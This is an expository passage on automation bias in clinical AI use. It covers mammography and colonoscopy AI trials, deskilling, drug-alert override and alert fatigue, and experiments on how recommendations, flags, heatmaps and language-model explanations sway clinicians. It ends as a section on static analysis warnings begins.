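A mark shows only where to look. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested what happens when AI also supplies a diagnosis. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. The categories are closely tied to follow-up, since category 2 means a harmless finding and a return to routine screening, while category 4 usually leads to a biopsy. The radiologists saw a category they believed came from an AI system, and for 12 of the mammograms it was wrong.

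When the suggested category was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct one about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. Wrong suggestions therefore made even the most experienced radiologists far less accurate. Inside Precision Medicine reported that the researchers had expected less experienced radiologists to be more vulnerable.

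These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones and have no unaided baseline, so they do not show how many mistakes the AI caused. BI-RADS categories also involve judgement, and radiologists often disagree about neighbouring ones. Even so, a drop from about 80% to 20% is much larger than the few percentage points by which false marks swayed readers in the British trial. This is probably because a radiologist can dismiss a false mark by recognising normal tissue at the spot, whereas a wrong category bears directly on the judgement the radiologist has to make. Similarly, in the icing experiment, a wrong command did more harm than a wrong status report.

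### Screening with current AI

Modern systems are trained on very large collections of mammograms and can score each examination for risk as well as mark suspicious areas. The best test of them so far is MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

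Half of the women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

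In MASAI, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. d′ therefore rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, whereas it had not changed in Fenton's study. The gain came from invasive cancers, not from *in situ* ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The older software had tended to find more *in situ* cancers. MASAI also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

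The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may or may not have reduced interval cancers. The trial met its goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse.

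The clearest difference from the older systems is greater accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a modern system gave its top score to 79.9% of 1,254 cancers and to about 9% of the healthy women. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, about 95 will get the top score, and 4 of those (roughly 4%) will have the disease. A mark from the older software raised a woman's chance of cancer from 0.5% to at most 0.7%. A lower score is also more reassuring than an unmarked film was, since about 1 in 900 of the remaining women would have cancer.

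Sorting mammograms by score probably explains most of the saving in work, because 90% of them no longer need a second reader. It is unlikely to explain the higher sensitivity, since removing second readers should, if anything, cause more misses. That improvement more likely came from showing radiologists the score, the marks or both. MASAI cannot separate these effects, because the AI group had sorting, scores and marks together. It also does not show whether having fewer false marks matters in itself, though Zheng's experiment suggests it does.

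*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations, describes a reader study in which AI raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. In a 2025 study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and the radiologists looked at less of the breast and spent longer on the areas with lesions. This narrower search may help when the AI is usually right, but a cancer that the AI misses would still be in the part of the breast that gets less attention.

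Many of those misses will be cancers that people also find hard to detect. The Norwegian system gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers. *Performance across different versions* compared an older and a newer version of an AI model. The share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers stayed at about 45%, so the improvement was mostly in scoring cancers that radiologists were already catching.

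AI can correctly flag a mammogram as suspicious but mark the wrong place. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran AI on the earlier screening mammograms of 429 women who later had interval cancers. It gave 143 of them the top score. Two radiologists, looking back, could see some sign of the cancer and confirm that the AI had marked the right place in only 83 of those 143. For the other 60, the score alone might have led to a recall, but the radiologist would have had little to act on.

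Some screening programmes in Germany show the AI's mark only after the radiologist has judged the images. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in 2025, a "safety net" alerted radiologists when they had called a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, and showed them the suspicious area. Alerts appeared on 1.5% of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 19 alerts. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. An alert cannot cut short the radiologist's search because it appears afterwards, but radiologists who know the safety net is there may search less carefully from the start or lose some of their skill over the years.

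## Colonoscopy: finding polyps and classifying them

The Swedish mammography trial could not separate the effects of showing radiologists a location and showing them a score. Colonoscopy allows a cleaner comparison because finding a lesion and classifying it are separate software functions, and researchers have tested both.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The main aim is to find polyps, which are small growths. Adenomas, a common type, can turn into cancer, and so can sessile serrated lesions, which are rarer and flatter. Hyperplastic polyps are usually harmless. Doctors call the types that can become cancer *neoplastic*.

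Computer-aided detection (CADe) locates a suspected polyp by drawing a box around it on the live video. Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) labels the polyp as neoplastic or not, and that label nearly determines the remedy.

Normally the endoscopist removes the polyp and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* describes two shortcuts that a reliable label might allow for polyps of 5 mm or less. In "resect and discard", the endoscopist removes a neoplastic polyp and throws it away unexamined. In "diagnose and leave", the endoscopist leaves a hyperplastic polyp in place if it is in the rectum or the neighbouring sigmoid colon.

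### What the boxes add

In 2024 Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomised trials of CADe, covering 36,201 cases, and *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises the results. With CADe, the adenoma detection rate (the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma) rose from 36.7% to 44.7%, and the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy rose from 0.78 to 0.98, or one more for every five procedures. In trials that examined each patient twice in a row, the first examination missed 35.3% of adenomas without CADe and 16.1% with it.

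These gains seem to lie mostly in less dangerous lesions. According to the American College of Physicians' *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), the same trials did not show that CADe finds more advanced neoplasias, which are cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer, such as large ones. The medical newspaper The Hospitalist reported that a Spanish trial of 3,213 people at higher risk also found little advantage. However, advanced lesions are uncommon, so a trial can easily miss a modest improvement. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues reviewed the evidence for each system separately in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (2026) and were uncertain whether CADe helps more with small adenomas than with large ones.

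Finding more small adenomas could still prevent cancer, since some of them grow. Patients of endoscopists with high detection rates later have fewer bowel cancers. But an endoscopist who finds many adenomas unaided may be more careful, and so better at finding the dangerous ones too. Software that mainly helps find more tiny adenomas could raise the detection rate without preventing as many cancers as the higher rate would suggest. Downes and colleagues found no trial data on later cancers or deaths.

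CADe adds little time to the procedure. In Downes and colleagues' review, it lengthened camera withdrawal by 0.12 to 0.81 minutes, depending on the system. Unnecessary removals are a more serious problem. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports 9 extra seconds of withdrawal and 39% more hyperplastic polyps removed, which adds pathology bills and anxiety without preventing cancer. Most of these polyps are small and carry a low risk of complications, but any removal can cause bleeding or perforate the bowel. In such cases the box correctly marks a polyp, but removing it is a mistake.

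CADe has also performed worse in everyday practice than in the earlier trials. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a randomised trial with experienced endoscopists, the detection rate was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, another randomised trial with highly experienced endoscopists, also found no benefit. In *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024) report that several trials under ordinary conditions, including their own, failed to reproduce the early gains.

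Experience may explain part of the difference. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with CADe. Among the seven with less experience, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with CADe. Among the six experienced endoscopists, it did not rise (28.3% before and 26.7% with CADe). As with the bug-locating tools, marking a location helps most when the person would otherwise have missed it. Some earlier trials found gains at every level of experience, so experience is not the whole explanation.

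### Whether the labels improve on the endoscopist

CADx has a harder task than CADe because the endoscopist has already found the polyp and is looking at it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence-Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy* (Barua and colleagues, 2022) tested a system that used highly magnified images in Norway, the United Kingdom and Japan. *Artificial Intelligence for Real-Time Prediction of the Histology of Colorectal Polyps* (Rex, Bhavsar-Burke and colleagues, 2024) tested CADx with 49 general endoscopists at six American centres. Both studies used polyps of 5 mm or less and treated the pathologist's findings as the correct diagnosis. In the table, sensitivity refers to neoplastic polyps (adenomas, in the American study) and specificity to all the others.

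| | Polyps | Sensitivity, without and with CADx | Specificity, without and with CADx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barua and colleagues | 892 | 88.4%, 90.4% | 83.1%, 85.9% |
| Rex and colleagues | 2,695 | 90.7%, 90.8% | 59.5%, 64.7% |

Neither study found a significant gain in sensitivity. The American endoscopists' specificity did improve, but only slightly, and they still mistook more than a third of the harmless polyps for adenomas.

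In Barua's study, confidence rose much more than accuracy. Endoscopists classified about 85% of the polyps correctly without CADx and about 88% with it, but the share they classified with high confidence rose from 74.2% to 92.6%. Endoscopists would normally skip pathology only when they were confident, so CADx could lead them to skip it more often without making them much more accurate. CADx may not always raise confidence, however. Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Versus Unassisted Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, found similar confidence and accuracy with and without CADx in routine practice in Montreal. The software alone correctly identified only 76.1% of adenomas there, compared with 85.6% for the endoscopists who saw its labels, so they must have overruled many of its mistakes.

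Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Leaving Colorectal Polyps In Situ*, estimated what would happen if endoscopists acted on these judgements and left harmless-looking polyps in place. They combined four studies of 2,503 small polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon. Endoscopists would have wrongly left 8.2% of the neoplastic polyps without CADx and 7.5% with it. Of the polyps they judged harmless, 55.4% would have avoided removal without CADx and 58.4% with it. Both differences could be due to chance, and Hassan and colleagues concluded that CADx brought neither benefit nor harm.

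### What happens when the label is wrong

Average accuracy can stay the same because errors cancel out, as happened with mammograms. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, came closest to isolating the effect of adding a diagnosis to marking a polyp's location. They showed 21 endoscopists 504 video clips of polyps, first with only a box around the polyp and then, at least two weeks later, with the box and a label. The endoscopists classified 76.8% correctly with the box alone and 80.2% with the label.

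A correct label from the software multiplied the odds that the endoscopist classified the polyp correctly by 3.48, while a wrong label multiplied them by 0.54. If an endoscopist had an even chance of classifying a polyp correctly without the label, a correct label would raise that chance to 78% and a wrong one would lower it to 35%. The software was right about 85% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

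The endoscopists seem to have limited the damage by relying less on the software's labels when they seemed uncertain. A label could change from frame to frame or disappear, and the endoscopists took this flickering as a sign of uncertainty. When they initially disagreed with the software, they switched to its label 89% of the time if it seemed very certain and 28% of the time if it seemed very uncertain. Labels that seemed more certain were in fact more accurate.

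Wrong labels did more harm to experts than to beginners. Reverberi and colleagues think this is because experts were more willing to accept a wrong "adenoma" label, which is the cautious choice since it leads to an unnecessary removal rather than a missed lesion. The experiment has two weaknesses. Every endoscopist saw the clips without labels first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, and no patient was at risk.

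In real colonoscopies, the AI's "hyperplastic" (harmless) label is less reliable than its "neoplastic" label. Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, studied 754 polyps smaller than 10 mm. Among the labels that endoscopists accepted, 31.3% of the "hyperplastic" ones were wrong, compared with 10.9% of the "neoplastic" ones. The study gives no comparable error rates for endoscopists working without AI, and it included polyps that no one would propose to leave in place.

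Sessile serrated lesions are a particular problem because the software has no label for them. Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of CADx on Optical Diagnosis of Serrated and Advanced Colorectal Lesions*, found that endoscopists recognised 66.7% of these lesions when CADx called them non-neoplastic, but only 24.5% when it called them neoplastic. The neoplastic label may have misled the endoscopists, or some of the lesions may look so much like adenomas that both endoscopists and the software mistake them for adenomas. Overall, endoscopists with CADx did not recognise fewer of these lesions than those without it.

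### Seconds for a box, years for a label

If CADe puts a box on a fold of healthy bowel, the endoscopist looks, sees no polyp and moves on. Frequent false boxes can be tiring, but each one takes only seconds to dismiss.

The harm from a wrong label depends on what the endoscopist does next. Labelling a harmless polyp "neoplastic" can lead to a needless removal. If the endoscopist removes a polyp and discards it based on a wrong label, the patient may get the wrong date for the next colonoscopy, but the polyp is gone. If the endoscopist leaves an adenoma in the bowel because it was labelled "harmless", a pathologist has no tissue to examine, and the mistake may not be discovered until a later colonoscopy or a cancer diagnosis.

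Pathology therefore catches a wrong label only if the endoscopist removes the polyp anyway. In the study by Barua and colleagues, endoscopists removed every polyp they had imaged, so the error rates are known and no polyp was left in place because of a wrong label. In ordinary use, CADx would save money largely by eliminating this check. *Computer-aided diagnosis for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* reports that endoscopists fear the clinical and legal consequences of a wrong diagnosis, which is one reason the shortcuts have not been widely adopted.

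The American standard for leaving tiny polyps in place requires at least 90% of those judged harmless to be free of adenoma. In *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a 2026 study of CADx working alone, the figure was 74%. In *Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025) set out to test a proposal to skip pathology only when the endoscopist and the software agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the endoscopist has already seen the software's label, because labels sway people, as Reverberi's experiment shows.

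A single mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm, because a polyp of 5 mm or less rarely becomes cancer. But if leaving a tiny adenoma matters little, the benefit of CADe is also smaller, since it consists largely of finding tiny adenomas.

### Detection after the software is switched off

A tool that improves detection while it is on might still do harm if endoscopists become worse without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined this at four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

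After the software was introduced, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. With AI it was 25.3%, which is higher but no better than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect how to interpret the randomised trials. If using CADe on some days makes endoscopists less careful on the others, a trial comparing colonoscopy with and without it will overstate the software's benefit.

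The study was observational, and much else changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The patients were also somewhat different, although the decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. The researchers had no data on how long each inspection took, so they could not tell whether busier endoscopists had hurried. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change.

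The decline was also uneven. Among the endoscopists, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the later colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. The women and the two centres with the largest falls had started with unusually high rates, so part of the decline may be a return to normal after a few good months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

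Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in unassisted detection after they removed CADe, among experienced endoscopists (28.3% before, 27.2% after) or less experienced ones (31.9% before, 36.3% after). They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after CADe was introduced. Both studies lasted long enough for endoscopists to improve with practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

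The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using CADe on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. If so, it would be closer to a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, like the neglect of unmarked areas on mammograms. The experienced Norwegians may also have had little to lose because they had never relied on the software, which had not improved their detection.

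### Current guidance

Expert panels disagree about whether to recommend CADe. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against it. The AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* accepts that CADe finds more adenomas but rates the certainty of the evidence on cancer and deaths as very low. The Hospitalist (2025) reported that a panel convened by the medical journal The BMJ, which had collaborated with the AGA on the evidence review, recommended against CADe.

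NICE, which advises England's health service, was more favourable to CADe in March 2026. It allowed the use of five CADe tools while their makers collect more evidence over four years, according to its *New AI tools could help save lives by spotting warning signs*. But NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) restricts CADx, which classifies polyps, to research studies. Downes and colleagues, whose review informed that decision, found no guidance anywhere that recommended CADx.

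## Hospital alerts and treatment advice

Warnings in hospital prescribing software usually go further than a polyp label, which stops just short of recommending an action. When a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with one the patient already takes, a window interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the window describes the interaction and the possible harm, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. An alert with a recommendation is therefore a complete finding, in which the location is the pair of drugs, the diagnosis is the harm they can do together, and the remedy is the recommended action.

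The software can easily detect a risky pair of drugs by checking each order against a database of known interactions, but it is much harder to tell from a database whether the remedy suits the patient. Suppose a woman has taken the same two blood-pressure drugs for six years without trouble, and the software issues an alert when a new doctor renews both. The warning is accurate, because the combination can make people faint, but stopping one of the drugs could leave her worse off.

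### What an override means

A doctor *overrides* an alert by keeping the order that triggered it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

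Some of this spread comes from the type of alert. Reviewers usually approved more than 80% of allergy warning overrides, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Those warnings are mostly false alarms caused by inaccurate allergy records. For drug interactions, reviewers in one intensive care study approved none of the overrides, while reviewers in another approved 84%. A gap that wide probably comes more from the reviewers' rules than from the doctors' decisions.

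The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts suggest that they often reject only the proposed remedy. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient "as recommended" (33%) or adjust the dose "as recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of overrides, the doctor's stated reason implied that the interaction was real, but the doctor kept the drug. All of these count as failures of the alert in the override rate. The stated reasons are weak evidence, though, because doctors pick them from a menu, and picking one may be the quickest way to close the window.

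Kidney alerts, which warn that a patient's kidneys may be too weak for a drug, show the pattern more clearly. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary dip or fluctuation in kidney function. The reading was below the drug's limit, but the patient did not need a different prescription. But only 29.4% of the 289 overrides in the study were appropriate, so doctors were also dismissing many alerts they should have acted on.

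Wrongly overriding a drug interaction alert can be a serious mistake. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care, from a system that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most often to be appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to excess serotonin. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked for harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

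### Why repeated alerts change the criterion

Doctors who see many unhelpful alerts start to require more evidence before they act on one. In signal detection terms, their criterion becomes stricter, and up to a point this is sensible. Suppose that changing a prescription needlessly is as bad as failing to change a dangerous one. If half of all alerts call for a change, a doctor should make one whenever the evidence in the patient's record favors it even slightly. If only one in ten does, the odds start at nine to one against a change, and that evidence has to be strong enough to overcome them.

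Doctors with a strict criterion still heed an alert when the evidence for it is strong. The larger danger is that they stop looking at the evidence. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that doctors miss the true ones along with the false. This also lowers d′, the measure of how well they tell the two apart.

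The usual name for this is *alert fatigue*. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways it could arise. One is cognitive overload, when doctors have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The other is desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. If a hospital suppressed repeated alerts, that would help with desensitisation but might do little for an overloaded doctor.

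In the kidney study, 544 prescribers each received no more than 20 kidney alerts in three years and overrode 70% of them on average. The 40 who received more overrode 90.5%. The prescribers who overrode most often made slightly fewer appropriate overrides than the rest. This counts against the possibility that the 40 overrode more alerts because they treated more kidney patients and knew better when a low reading was harmless.

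### A recommendation or a flag

If the remedy is the part that most often fails, an AI system could report the problem without proposing one. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

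A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without AI. The other participants also saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. One version was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever the man's race or religion. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the other version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

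They also varied the wording. Some participants saw a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or nothing if the model's output favoured medical help. The contrast resembles the one between command and status displays in the cockpit. The table shows how much a police suggestion changed the odds that a participant called the police.

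| Odds ratio for calling the police | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. A clinician who would otherwise call the police half the time would do so about 74% of the time after a recommendation from the biased model, and about 47% of the time after a flag from the same model.

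The baseline group treated all the men alike. When clinicians saw the biased model's recommendations, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. With the biased model's flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant difference by race or religion.

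Adam and colleagues think that the flag left people enough leeway to correct the model. A participant who reads "risk of violence" still has to decide whether the man described sounds violent, most obviously by rereading the summary. The researchers also suggest that clinicians thought the biased model raised flags unreasonably often.

One possible reason the flags passed on less bias is that people mostly ignored them. Non-experts did not clearly respond to either model's flags. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's. The confidence intervals for those two results overlap (1.04 to 2.38 and 0.57 to 1.33), so the difference may not reflect good judgement. The experiment also had no agreed right answer for each call, so it can't show how many good decisions people lost by paying less attention to the flags.

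The baseline result also warrants some caution because the summaries stated race and religion outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name or a voice might have brought out prejudices that this wording did not.

### What a highlighted region tells a doctor

Medical AI often supports a diagnosis by highlighting part of an image. An experiment in 2022 tested whether this helps physicians, with 220 participants in the United States, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region the diagnosis was based on. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's.

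| Physicians' accuracy | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference between physicians with and without boxes could be due to chance. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice (about 19 seconds instead of 23) and accepted it sooner, whether or not it was right. One X-ray showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone. All 75 physicians who saw a box with the right diagnosis answered correctly, compared with 3 of the 23 who saw a box with a wrong diagnosis, a thickened patch on the lining of the lung. Physicians did not record an answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment does not show how many would have been right without it.

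Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did measure unaided performance, and tested whether highlighting could help clinicians notice that a model was badly wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Clinicians were about 73% accurate on their own. A reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it included a heatmap of the areas it had used.

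The researchers also built biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps showed that the models relied on irrelevant features such as low bone density, but adding them only reduced the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

The heatmap may have failed because a highlighted region can mean either that the disease is there or that the model based its answer on that area. A doctor who understands a heatmap over thin bones in the second sense has a reason to distrust a diagnosis of pneumonia, whereas one who reads it as a mark of disease may just see a diagnosis with some evidence attached. Jabbour made a similar point, that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means.

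In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), doctors used AI to help judge how far cancers had spread. Highlighted regions let them check whether the AI had found a real lesion, but not whether it had worked out the stage correctly, and treatment depends heavily on the stage.

Broader evidence on explanations is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and only slightly further, to 88.5%, when highlighting was added. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies counted in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

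### Wrong advice from language models

Wrong treatment advice from AI can make doctors less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* cites an experiment on prescribing antidepressants in which incorrect AI recommendations had this effect on clinicians. Language models add fluent written arguments to such advice. It seems plausible that these arguments make people more likely to follow the advice, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) found no study that had tested this directly.

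*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 paper, reports a trial in which some physicians received language-model advice with planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70% did. The group whose suggestions contained clinically significant mistakes did significantly worse than the group given error-free suggestions. Training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT were evidently not enough to protect them, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped because everyone had taken the course.

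Other recent experiments used the models' own mistakes, which are fewer but more realistic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

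The physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it.

A citation, much like a highlighted region, gives the doctor a place to check and makes the answer look better founded. Relying on citations was reasonable on the whole, because the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought the source supported the answer and on 65.8% of the others. The figures on failures are based on small numbers, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

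*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4, a model several generations old by then. In the study, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Some worked without AI, and the others saw a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The single diagnosis and the list brought no significant gain.

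Radiologists were misled more often by a list of possible diagnoses than by a single one. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was sound. The figure was 25% to 31% with a single wrong diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. Each format was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 patients, and not always the same ones, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the results suggest that making advice sound less pushy, as a list does, is not enough to make it safer. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because it gave radiologists separate steps to check against the scan.

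### When a flag is too vague to use

Flags seem safer than recommendations when the output is wrong, partly because they have less influence on clinicians, but that is a disadvantage when the output is right. As with the cockpit aids, whether flags are the better choice depends on how often the aid is right and how much harm its mistakes do.

A flag is useful only if the recipient can tell from it what to check. The crisis-hotline flag met this requirement because "risk of violence" was the one thing the recipient needed to know to choose between the two available actions. Hospital monitoring alerts are often less clear. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from devices worn by patients. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Alerts more often added work and interruptions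 than gave staff clear guidance, and some staff switched them off. False alarms were a large part of the problem, so the review does not show that adding a recommended action would have solved it.

A nurse who gets an alert that a patient "may be deteriorating" has to examine the whole patient and, if nothing obvious turns up, cannot tell a false alarm from an early warning. An alert that the patient's breathing rate has doubled in an hour doesn't recommend a treatment either, but the nurse can check it within a minute by counting breaths. The nurse or doctor can then choose the treatment, provided they know what fast breathing might mean and have the authority to act on it. An inexperienced nurse alone on a night shift may need the alert to include at least a first step, such as whom to call.

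Even an alert that gives a specific instruction can fail if it reaches a doctor who is busy with another task. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One gave the example of a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status.

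## Static analysis warnings at Coverity, Google and Facebook

Software companies face the same problem with automatic warnings about code. Engineers at Coverity, Google and Facebook have described what made programmers act on these warnings or ignore them. The warnings come from *static analysis*, which examines a program's text for possible defects without running it. A static analysis tool can find crashes that no test has triggered, because it can consider routes through the program that no test has taken. It also raises false alarms, because some of those routes can never occur.

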